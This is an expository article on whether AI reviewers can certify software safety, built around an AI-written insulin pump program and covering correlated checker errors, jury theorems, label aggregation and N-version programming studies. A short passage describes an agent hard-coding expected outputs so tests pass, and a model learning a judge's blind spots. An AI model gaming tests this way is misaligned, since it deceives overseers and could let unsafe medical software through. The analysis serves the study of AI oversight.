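# Whether one AI system can certify that another is safe

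## What certifying a system's safety means

Safety certification is a formal check on a product by someone other than its maker, ending in a written statement that the product meets a safety requirement. Aviation regulators certify airplanes and engines this way, and medical device regulators run comparable reviews. AI systems now write much of the software in many kinds of products, and other AI systems often review it, so whether a reviewer's approval gives real assurance of safety is a practical question.

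An insulin pump is a wearable device that pushes insulin under the skin of a person with diabetes. It delivers a slow background supply (basal insulin) and extra doses (boluses) that the wearer requests, typically at meals. Too little insulin lets blood sugar climb, and too much can push it low enough to kill. Suppose an AI system has written the control program for a new pump, and three other AI systems read it and each report that it is safe.

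If three AI systems review the program that controls a drug pump and none objects, the pump's maker has some evidence that the program is safe, provided these systems usually object to dangerous programs. The maker does not yet know how often they do. A regulator has about the same evidence, but must also consider that the company hoping to sell the pump chose the reviewers. The patient learns the least, because she cannot examine the program or question the reports, and no AI system will be held responsible if the dose is wrong.

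Faults in pump software can be very small. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes the 2023 recall of a pump's phone app that ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first. A wearer who typed ".2" for two tenths of a unit saw a request for 2 units, and one who typed ".20" could see 20. Users could still catch the error on the confirmation screen, and the FDA counted two injuries and no deaths across 28,919 recalled devices. If the AI-written program had the same fault and all three AI systems overlooked it, their reports would look exactly as they do now.

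### The basic terms

A checker is any person, program or AI system that examines something and approves or rejects it. The three AI systems are checkers, as are an engineer at the FDA and a ten-line script that types ".2" into the dose screen and compares the result with 0.2. A false acceptance is approval of something unsafe or wrong, so if the pump program drops the decimal point, all three approvals are false acceptances. Counting false acceptances requires ground truth, which is the correct answer, known from a source other than the checkers being tested. For the pump, ground truth might be a laboratory measurement of the insulin that came out or a fault that a tester planted on purpose, but not a fourth AI system's opinion.

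A specification is the written statement of what a system must and must not do. *A Model-Based Approach to Support Validation of Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silva, Almeida and colleagues, 2015) gives a short one for a simulated insulin pump. When the cartridge is empty, the pump must register this and then stop after a delay. When the cartridge holds less than the dose due, the pump must stop. In basal mode, the pump must deliver exactly the programmed dose.

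Verification means using evidence that doesn't depend on the checker's opinion to show that a system meets its specification. Silva and colleagues did this with a tool that uses formal methods, which prove properties by reasoning mathematically about a model's possible behaviours rather than sampling a few runs. The tool confirmed all three requirements, and the analysis took an average of 160 seconds on an ordinary PC.

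Validation means showing that the specification itself captures what people need, including safety. In *General Principles of Software Validation*, the FDA asks for objective evidence that software specifications match user needs and intended uses. If the third requirement above were extended to boluses, the app with the decimal-point fault would still pass, because the pump delivered the programmed dose. The wearer wanted 0.2 units, but the screen showed 2 units and the wearer confirmed that dose.

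Engineers have found validation to be the harder job. Safety-critical software specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. Investigators have traced all modern aircraft failures to the validation of requirements, sometimes along with wider failures in the organisations involved. Their main example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor feeding the flight-control software. Similarly, if the pump's specification leaves out doses typed with a leading decimal point, three AI systems could correctly report that the program matches the specification and approve a pump that overdoses people.

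A second Omnipod recall resulted from an assumption of this kind. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) concerns the iPhone version of the app, which failed to recognise a comma as a decimal separator. The app was sold only in the United States, where people write decimals with a point, but users could set their phones to a region that uses commas. A user who did so could ask for 0.1 units and get 1. The FDA attributed the fault to software design.

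A safety case is a document in which a maker argues, step by step and from evidence, that its product is safe enough for a stated use. The FDA's 2014 guidance recommends one for infusion pumps and divides it into claims about the device, evidence, and arguments that link the two. The evidence may include test data, analysis, established facts and expert opinion. In the arguments, the pump's maker must explain why the evidence is adequate and how much confidence it deserves. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. An AI system's approval could therefore enter the pump's safety case as something like expert opinion. The maker would then have to give the regulator a reason to trust that opinion, and it isn't obvious that two more approvals of the same kind would provide one.

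To certify a system is to state, based on evidence others can examine, that it meets a specified safety requirement, and to take responsibility if that statement is wrong. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) records that international standards define certification as attestation by a third party. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard behind that definition, requires a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no interest as a user. When a maker hires an outside body and controls its work, the standard still classes the work as the maker's own. On that reading, three AI systems that the pump's maker selects, instructs and runs are part of the maker's internal checking, whichever companies built them.

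In the standard, "independence" means freedom from another party's control or authority. Two bodies can be independent in this sense and still overlook the same fault. The standard also does not settle who is liable for a mistake. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the standard's note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Responsibility has to come from law, contract or a professional licence. A company can take on such responsibility for what its AI system approves, but the AI system cannot.

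### Testing, opinion and watching a system in use

Testing is one source of evidence for a certificate. A test shows how a system behaved in the cases tried, but the untried cases can be important. In the simulated runs that Silva and colleagues used to measure test coverage, the insulin cartridge never ran empty, so the runs did not test whether the pump stops when it is empty, and the formal analysis had to cover that case.

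Testing also takes too long when failures would be very dangerous. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for the same number again without failing is only about 50–50, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, and even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century. A pump may have a less strict target, but engineers would still need to test it for about as many hours as they promise it will run.

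Prior confidence from examining the design makes certification feasible. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers with strong, justified confidence that a system has no faults can treat a failure-free period of testing as support for a failure-free period about ten times as long. An AI checker's approval might in principle supply some of that prior confidence. But if the checker wrongly approved a faulty system, the fault would get through and the maker would also test for less time because of the approval.

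The main difference between a certificate and an opinion is that a certificate commits people to more. Saying that an insulin pump's software is safe doesn't specify which patients, which doses or what failure rate the speaker has in mind. In *Insulin Pump Software Certification*, Chen, Lawford and colleagues describe the goal of certification as determining systematically whether a product satisfies accepted, well-defined and measurable criteria. If a report calls a pump safe without stating any criterion, nobody can find out that the report is wrong until somebody is hurt.

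Monitoring a system in use catches problems that earlier checks missed, but sometimes only after people have been injured. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which could detect a blockage where there was none and suspend insulin until the wearer responded to the alarm. The manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The FDA had already listed false alarms as a hazard in its 2014 guidance, with possible causes such as a sensor out of calibration or a wrongly set alarm threshold. The agency uses reports from the field to test the arguments in safety cases, so monitoring and certification inform each other.

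### A product that AI made, and an AI system itself

"Certifying AI" can refer to two different jobs. One is to certify something an AI system made, such as the pump's control program. That program is a fixed text that engineers can run, compare with a specification and sometimes prove things about. They can do this without understanding the AI system that wrote it, because an error such as a missing decimal point is in the program itself.

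The other job is to certify an AI system itself, for instance one that sets insulin doses while the patient sleeps, or a general-purpose assistant. Such a system gets its behaviour from training, and engineers cannot work out that behaviour by inspecting its internals as they can by reading a program. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane, because hazards arise from the software's surroundings as well as the software itself. A general-purpose model has open-ended uses, and its developer does not know what surroundings customers will put it in, so those customers have to do much of the hazard analysis.

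The system to be certified can be defined more or less broadly. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that it may be a model alone, or an agent that already includes its own guardrails and supporting software. If supervisory models and monitoring are added around it, the whole assembly may need certifying. In that case, a regulator assessing a dosing system must also examine the AI checker that guards it.

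Some limited guarantees for AI systems already exist. *Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts a benchmark score, which measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of tests that developers can overfit or game, with a certificate that states the conditions under which it can fail. One of its tools certifies, at a stated level of confidence, what a user can and cannot make a deployed model do. These guarantees mostly cover single features or layers, and extending them to full systems has so far only been proposed.

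### Language models as checkers

The usual AI checker is now a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next in documents and computer code, then trained further to follow instructions. The same model that writes a program can also review someone else's. Developers use models to grade other models' answers when they compare two versions of a system, because human graders are slow and expensive. Programmers ask models to review code before accepting it. Developers also train one model by rewarding the answers that another model rates highly, and the model being trained can then learn the judge's blind spots.

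*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners, including one in financial analytics who treats AI "as a junior developer" and counts cross-checking between models as a validation technique. Another wants evaluations to look for cheating, such as an agent that writes the expected outputs straight into its program so that the tests pass. Cross-checking may not catch such cheating, because reviewing models that see only that the tests passed may all approve the program for the wrong reason.

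### The argument against relying on agreement

The sceptical argument about the three approvals has four premises.

1. An approval is evidence only so far as the checker would have objected to an unsafe design. A checker that approves every pump program it reads has told the maker nothing.
2. A further approval adds only so far as the checkers' failures are not shared. Chen and colleagues recommend running two or more code-analysis tools on pump software because different tools tend to find different errors. Running one tool twice would not help.
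3. Similar AI systems share many failures. Their developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods, and sometimes train one on the output of another.
4. Agreement does not reveal which failures are shared. Three checkers that all understood the dose screen and three that all forgot about ".2" hand in the same three approvals.

The conclusion is that agreement alone cannot support a certificate.

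The first two premises follow from what evidence is, and probability theory can quantify them. The third is an empirical claim. Experiments have to measure how far it holds, and it could become less true if developers built systems that differed more from one another. However, the argument does not need it to hold for every group of checkers. If the pump's maker cannot rule out a shared blind spot, the fourth premise is enough to show that the maker cannot infer safety from the checkers' agreement.

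The conclusion is also limited to approvals. If one of the three AI systems had objected and pointed to the line that drops the decimal point, the maker could have typed ".2" and seen the fault without having to trust the AI system.

Defenders of AI checking point out that checking is often easier than making. It takes care to write a dose screen that handles every way of typing a number, but a single input can expose a bad one. They add that developers can measure and improve AI checkers. A developer can plant several hundred known faults in pump programs, count how many faulty programs the checker accepts, retrain it and count again. Few organisations do this with their human reviewers.

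People also cannot read everything AI now produces, so for much software the realistic alternative to an AI checker is no checker. Quality Digest, a trade publication, cites an estimate that AI coding assistants generate 40% or more of new code in enterprise development. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* uses the term "dark code" for code that no human has read, and reports that many regulatory consultants consider a program built this way incompatible with FDA clearance.

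This is a strong case for using AI checkers, and most of it is compatible with the sceptic's conclusion. A checker with a measured false acceptance rate provides evidence from ground truth, not just agreement. The ease of checking helps less with approvals than with objections, because one bad input proves a program faulty, while approving it means judging that no bad input exists. The remaining dispute is whether a rate measured on planted faults holds for faults that nobody thought to plant. For example, a test set for pump software could include hundreds of wrong units, stuck keys and failed alarms but no dose typed as ".2".

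## What agreement between checkers shows

Probability theory can quantify how strongly the three approvals support the conclusion that the pump program is safe, but the calculation needs rates measured against ground truth. Suppose that 10% of pump programs like this one are unsafe, and that each AI checker accepts 10% of the unsafe programs and 95% of the safe ones. The rest of the section uses these rates, which are invented for illustration.

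### The value of a second approval

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved program is unsafe is the share of all programs that are both unsafe and approved, divided by the share that are approved. If 10,000 of 100,000 programs are unsafe, and one checker approves 1,000 of those and 85,500 of the safe ones, then 1,000 of the 86,500 approved programs are unsafe. A single approval therefore lowers the chance that a program is unsafe from 10% to about 1.2%.

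The effect of a second approval depends on how the two checkers' mistakes are related. If they err independently, the second checker catches 90% of the unsafe programs that the first approved, the same share it catches of unsafe programs in general. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much more often two checkers err on the same cases than they would by chance. It is 0 when their errors are independent, 1 when they always err on the same cases, and negative when they err together less often than chance predicts. The last row below assumes a correlation of 0.4 on both safe and unsafe programs.

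| Approvals | Unsafe programs accepted, of 10,000 | Safe programs accepted, of 90,000 | Chance that an accepted program is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 85,500 | 1.2% |
| Two, independent | 100 | 81,225 | 0.12% |
| Two, ρ = 0.4 | 460 | 82,935 | 0.55% |

A second approval from an independent checker divides the risk by more than nine, while one from the correlated checker roughly halves it. When the first checker has missed a fault, the correlated checker also misses it 46% of the time, compared with 10% for an independent checker.

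The chance that an approved program is unsafe also depends on how many programs were unsafe to begin with. If half were, a program with one approval would still have a 9.5% chance of being unsafe.

### How often two checkers are wrong together

False agreement happens when two or more checkers all accept the same unsafe or wrong thing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculates the rate of false agreement between two checkers from their error rates and the correlation between their errors.

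Consider only the unsafe programs. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a program and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two false acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept, so its average is the false agreement rate, FA. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is therefore FA − p₁p₂. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

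FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂))

For the pump, this is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.046, which gives the 460 in the table. The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Even without knowing ρ, the maker can set limits on false agreement:

max(0, p₁+p₂−1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because the unsafe programs that both checkers accept cannot outnumber those the stricter one accepts. The lower limit matters only for very lenient checkers. If one accepts 60% of unsafe programs and the other 70%, they must overlap on at least 30%.

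If one checker wrongly approves 10% of unsafe programs and another wrongly approves 5%, both will approve 0.5% of unsafe programs if their errors are independent, but 5% in the worst case. In that case, the first checker makes every mistake the second makes, so requiring both approvals is no safer than using the second checker alone. The correlation between their errors is still only about 0.69, because checkers with different error rates cannot err on exactly the same cases. A maker who took this figure to mean that some independence was left would be mistaken.

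Lower correlation doesn't guarantee less false agreement either. Suppose the maker replaces the second pump checker with a very different one that has a correlation of only 0.15 with the first but accepts 30% of unsafe programs. False agreement rises from 4.6% to 5.1%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for adding more checkers is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it. A group takes a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. There are two conditions:

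- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no statistical bearing on whether the others are.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1.

Each of the pump's checkers correctly judges 90% of unsafe programs and 95% of safe ones. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three checkers would accept 2.8% of unsafe programs, a vote of five would accept 0.9%, and a vote of nine would accept less than 0.1%.

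Independence is the condition that fails. Keeping voters apart doesn't make their votes independent, because shared evidence or concepts can still influence them all. Three AI systems that never exchange a message still read the same pump program and specification, and may have learned from much of the same text.

One way to repair the theorem is to hold the common causes fixed, so that the remaining differences between voters are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this usually moves the problem to the other condition, that each voter is right more often than wrong. Suppose one unsafe program in ten has an awkward fault like the dropped decimal point, which each checker misses two times out of three. Each checker misses only 1 in 27 of the other unsafe programs. Overall, each still misses 10%, and any two have an error correlation of about 0.4. Within each kind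 of program the checkers err independently, but on the awkward kind they are wrong more often than right, so adding checkers makes a wrong majority more likely. A majority of three accepts 7.8% of all unsafe programs, and a majority of five accepts 7.9%. As the panel grows, the figure approaches the 10% that a single checker misses.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a general limit of this kind. If jurors interpret the same evidence independently, and each interprets it correctly more often than not, then as more jurors are added, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors reduces mistakes in interpretation but cannot correct the evidence itself. For the pump's checkers, that evidence includes the specification.

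### The effective number of checkers

The effective number of checkers is the number of fully independent checkers that would carry as much information as the actual group. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates it for panels of AI judges with a formula from survey sampling. If k checkers' errors all have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1+(k−1)ρ)/k. The average for n independent checkers has variance σ²/n. Setting these equal gives:

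n = k/(1+(k−1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, two checkers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, three to 1.7 and nine to 2.1. As the number of checkers grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation can be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent checkers. A maker can use this to decide whether to pay for a tenth checker. Kohli's panel of nine language models was equivalent to about two independent checkers.

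The formula applies to averages, so it gives only a rough guide to the risk left after unanimous approval. Treating the two correlated pump checkers as 1.4 independent ones in Bayes' rule gives a risk of about 0.44%, but the correct figure is 0.55%. The formula also assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated.

### Three or more checkers

The joint failure rate, β, is the share of cases on which every checker in a group is wrong. For two checkers reviewing unsafe programs, β is the false agreement rate. For three or more, knowing every error rate and every pairwise correlation exactly is not enough to determine β.

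The table below shows two possible groups of three checkers, each reviewing 1,000 unsafe pump programs.

| Programs accepted by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 838 | 792 |
| Exactly one checker | 24 | 162 |
| Exactly two checkers | 138 | 0 |
| All three checkers | 0 | 46 |

The programs in the middle rows are spread evenly over the checkers and pairs. In both groups, each checker accepts 100 programs and each pair jointly accepts 46, so every error rate is 10% and every pairwise correlation is 0.4. But β is zero in Group A, so any program that Group A approves unanimously is safe. In Group B, β is 4.6%, and any unsafe program that gets past two checkers also gets past the third, so the maker learns almost nothing new from the third approval.

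Majority voting reverses the ranking. A majority in Group A accepts 13.8% of unsafe programs, more than a single checker does, while a majority in Group B accepts 4.6%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that in elections, too, identical pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracies.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise figures cannot determine β. In its example, three checkers each err half the time and each pair errs together a quarter of the time, yet β can be zero or one quarter.

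Chen also shows that no method can achieve an accuracy above 1−β by combining the checkers' answers alone. Majority votes, weighted votes and systems that choose which checker to trust on each case all return an answer that some checker gave, so they are wrong whenever every checker is wrong. Doing better requires other information, such as a measurement of the insulin that came out of the pump.

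The maker can reach this limit on unsafe programs by rejecting any program that one or more checkers object to. With three independent checkers, the maker would also reject about 14% of safe programs.

Adding checkers can lower β, but there may be a floor below which it cannot fall. Suppose each checker wrongly passes 10% of unsafe programs, including 2% that fool every checker, and the checkers err independently on the rest. Then β is 2.7% with two checkers and 2.05% with three, and it stays above 2% however many are added. Standard statistical models fitted to pairwise correlations can fail to capture this floor and predict that β shrinks towards zero, so they become more misleading as the group grows. Across 67 language models, Chen found a gap in this direction, with joint errors more common than predicted.

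The maker therefore has to estimate β directly, by counting how many known faults get past every checker. This takes many test cases. In Chen's study, the models never all failed together on one set of 130 questions, but the data were still consistent with a β of up to about 3%.

### Why votes alone cannot reveal accuracy

Counting the faults that every checker misses requires ground truth. Inferring accuracy from how often the checkers agree would be much easier, but it assumes that checkers who nearly always agree are nearly always right.

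Suppose three checkers review 1,000 pump programs, unanimously approving 900 and unanimously rejecting 100. The 900 may all be safe and the 100 all unsafe, in which case the checkers made no mistakes. Or 100 of the approved programs may drop a leading decimal point, an error all three checkers missed, in which case they accepted half of the 200 unsafe programs. The votes are the same either way, so any calculation that uses only the votes must give the same answer. More votes of the same kind don't help, because the checkers can repeat the same mistake on new programs.

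Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, compares the problem to grading a test without an answer key. A test with 1,000 two-choice questions allows 167,668,501 combinations of how many questions have each correct answer and how many of each kind a test-taker gets right. Seeing one test-taker's answers reduces these to about 250,000. Logic can rule out many grades this way, but only the answer key can establish which remaining grade is correct.

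Contradictions are a partial exception. Gorbett and colleagues ask each checker separately about two opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two checkers both accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Counting such cases gives a minimum rate of false agreement. But if both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, their votes look just like correct votes. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two checkers share errors on 10 of 100 pairs of claims but contradict themselves on only six of those, so the count misses the other four.

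### The assumption behind the Dawid–Skene method

Statisticians have a well-known way to estimate accuracy from agreement, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 to rate the judgements of doctors reviewing patient files. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes the method and applies it to two language models. The method assumes that each case has a true answer that nobody observes, and that each checker has its own table of error rates, which gives the chance of each verdict for each true answer. It starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate the error tables. It then uses the tables to improve the guess, giving more weight to checkers that seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

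The method avoids the two-worlds problem by assuming that the checkers' verdicts are independent given the true answer. This rules out a shared blind spot from the start.

The error rate that can be inferred from agreement depends heavily on how correlated the checkers' errors are. In a simplified case, suppose two checkers have the same error rate e on both safe and unsafe programs, and their errors have correlation ρ. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is 1 − 2e(1−e)(1−ρ). If they agree on 82% of programs and their errors are independent, then e is 10%. (It could also be 90%, so the method must also assume that checkers are usually right.) At ρ = 0.4, the same 82% agreement means an error rate of about 18%. At ρ = 0.64, it means an error rate of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

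*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models because they share training data and methods. Without that assumption, the votes give only a range of possible accuracies. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three AI judges, two of which tend to agree with each other whatever the truth is. In this case, a method that treats the votes as separate evidence predicts the opposite label from the correct calculation, even when it starts from each judge's true error rates.

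Some ground truth can help. The GitHub study started its estimates from 400 human-labelled examples. Such examples can also show whether the checkers' errors are independent, if there are enough to include mistakes the checkers share.

### What agreement and disagreement do show

Agreement still has some value. In the pump example, a second approval cut the risk from 1.2% to 0.55% even though it was correlated with the first. On Kohli's main test, unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel's verdicts overall. However, nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

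Unanimity in a large group can even count against its verdict. *Too good to be true* (2016) studies police line-ups, which can be so badly arranged that they steer every witness to the same person. Even if this happens in one line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Honest witnesses make enough mistakes that ten of them would rarely all agree at a fair line-up, so a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation.

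Adding checkers can also make unanimous approval less reassuring for the pump's maker. Suppose a software error makes every checker approve in 1% of reviews, whatever the program, and the checkers are otherwise independent. The chance that a unanimously approved program is unsafe falls to 0.14% with four checkers, then rises to about 1.3% with 50, roughly the same as with one. Fifty working checkers would nearly always include at least one that wrongly objected to a safe program, so unanimous approval from that many suggests the software error has occurred.

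Some dissent is normal even in a reliable panel. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will have at least two on each side in about 61% of cases. Their majority is still right more than 99.999% of the time. If a real panel splits much less often than independent advisers would, its members may be sharing errors. Easy questions also reduce dissent, so Sasahara and colleagues would first adjust for question difficulty and differences in accuracy.

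Disagreement between checkers supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If one checker calls a program safe and another calls it unsafe by the same standard, exactly one of them is wrong, and we can know this without knowing whether the program is actually safe. So if two checkers disagree on 6% of programs, their error rates must add up to at least 6%.

A disagreement between two checkers doesn't show which one is wrong. In the pump example, about 17% of the programs they disagree on are unsafe, compared with 10% of all programs, so roughly five disagreements in six are false alarms. The 17% figure is the same whether the checkers are independent or correlated at 0.4, but correlation makes disagreements rarer. Independent checkers would disagree on 18% of the unsafe programs, giving the maker a reason to investigate them, while correlated checkers would disagree on only 10.8%.

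## Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

The pump example used an invented error correlation of 0.4. Since the 1980s, software engineers have measured real correlations by counting how often separately written versions of a program fail on the same input. They wanted to know whether N-version programming works. In this method, several teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

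*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists the savings that supporters expected from multi-version programming. Supporters believed engineers could test two versions against each other without working out the correct answers, because two programs that agreed were unlikely to share a fault. They also believed each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail from hobbyists. Airbus already used paired programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish railways used them for signalling around Gothenburg. But nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether the versions failed independently.

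### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nine students at the University of Virginia, where Knight taught, and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, where Leveson taught, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

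Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

On 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Exactly two failed on 551 of these and exactly three on 343, and on two tests eight of the 27 programs failed. To see what independence would predict, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' separate failure rates. The chance that none fails on a given test is P₀ = (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₂₇). If P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance of a joint failure is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 joint failures in a million tests, a tenth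 of the actual number. For K joint failures in n tests, the test statistic is:

z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1−P)) = 100.51

The number of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

The two groups of students worked 3,000 miles apart, but some of their programs failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Chance alone would give an overlap of less than one test. The correlation between the two programs' errors is only about 0.59 because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other tests.

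Some of the shared failures came from a simple mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, that angle is 0 degrees at either end point and 180 degrees at the middle one. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

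Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on many of the same tests. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

### The critics and the reply

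Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said the programs came from a casual classroom process and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They also thought the task was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages for the flight-control program in their own study. Identical faults had been rare in that study.

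Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than the critics had published for any of their own programs. Students tested their programs themselves, and the programs then had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment. Professional experience did not prevent shared failures either, since an Irvine participant with more than ten years of it wrote faults whose failures correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. The longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ.

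Most importantly, the reply pointed out that the critics had looked for identical faults in the code but had not tested for shared failures. A voting system breaks down when versions fail on the same input, even if the faults in their code differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested for such failures in 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

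The critics had stronger support for their claim that better development would reduce shared faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares the NASA study with a later flight-control experiment that had stricter procedures and much more testing. The average group of three versions failed about a quarter as often as a single version in the NASA study, and about one-thirteenth as often in the later experiment.

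Voting had also helped in the original experiment. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that groups of three from the 27 programs were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an engineer who builds one such system cannot count on the average improvement.

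### Why independent work produces dependent failures

Shared mistakes only partly explain the joint failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs and found that apparently different logical errors could also make programs fail on the same inputs. Some inputs were special cases that caused trouble in several parts of the task.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out the consequences of this. Imagine every program that developers might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the chance that one picked at random fails on input x. Two teams that work entirely separately amount to two independent picks, so the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives:

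P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So if difficulty varies, the average pair of programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even when the two teams had no contact and no shared training.

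Suppose a pump's dose screen receives only two kinds of input. In 90% of cases the wearer types a digit first, and 1% of programs get this wrong. In the other 10% the wearer types the decimal point first, and 41% of programs get that wrong. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, nearly seven times as high. The difference of 1.44 percentage points is the variance in the failure rate across inputs.

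When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one. In this example, 82% of a program's failures come from inputs with the decimal point first, so once one program has failed, the chance that the other also fails rises from 5% to about 34%. With more programs, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor. Three programs will all fail on 0.69% of inputs, 55 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

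How far real programs depart from independence on average therefore depends on how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, measured this variation in about 3,000 first attempts at a fairly simple programming problem. The share of programs that failed ranged from 10% on the easiest input to 23% on the hardest. By their formula, a range this narrow can raise the rate of joint failures to at most about 17% above the independent rate. But these were poor programs that often failed even on the easiest input. For carefully written programs, most inputs are very easy and a few may not be, which makes the difficulty vary much more.

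Engineers can rarely use the formula to predict the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ(x) would require many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues also stress that the formula describes an average over all the pairs of programs that developers might have produced. A particular pair can do better or worse than that average, so engineers have to measure its reliability.

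### Deliberately different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalised this model in 1989 to teams that work in deliberately different ways, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that a program from each fails on the same input is:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

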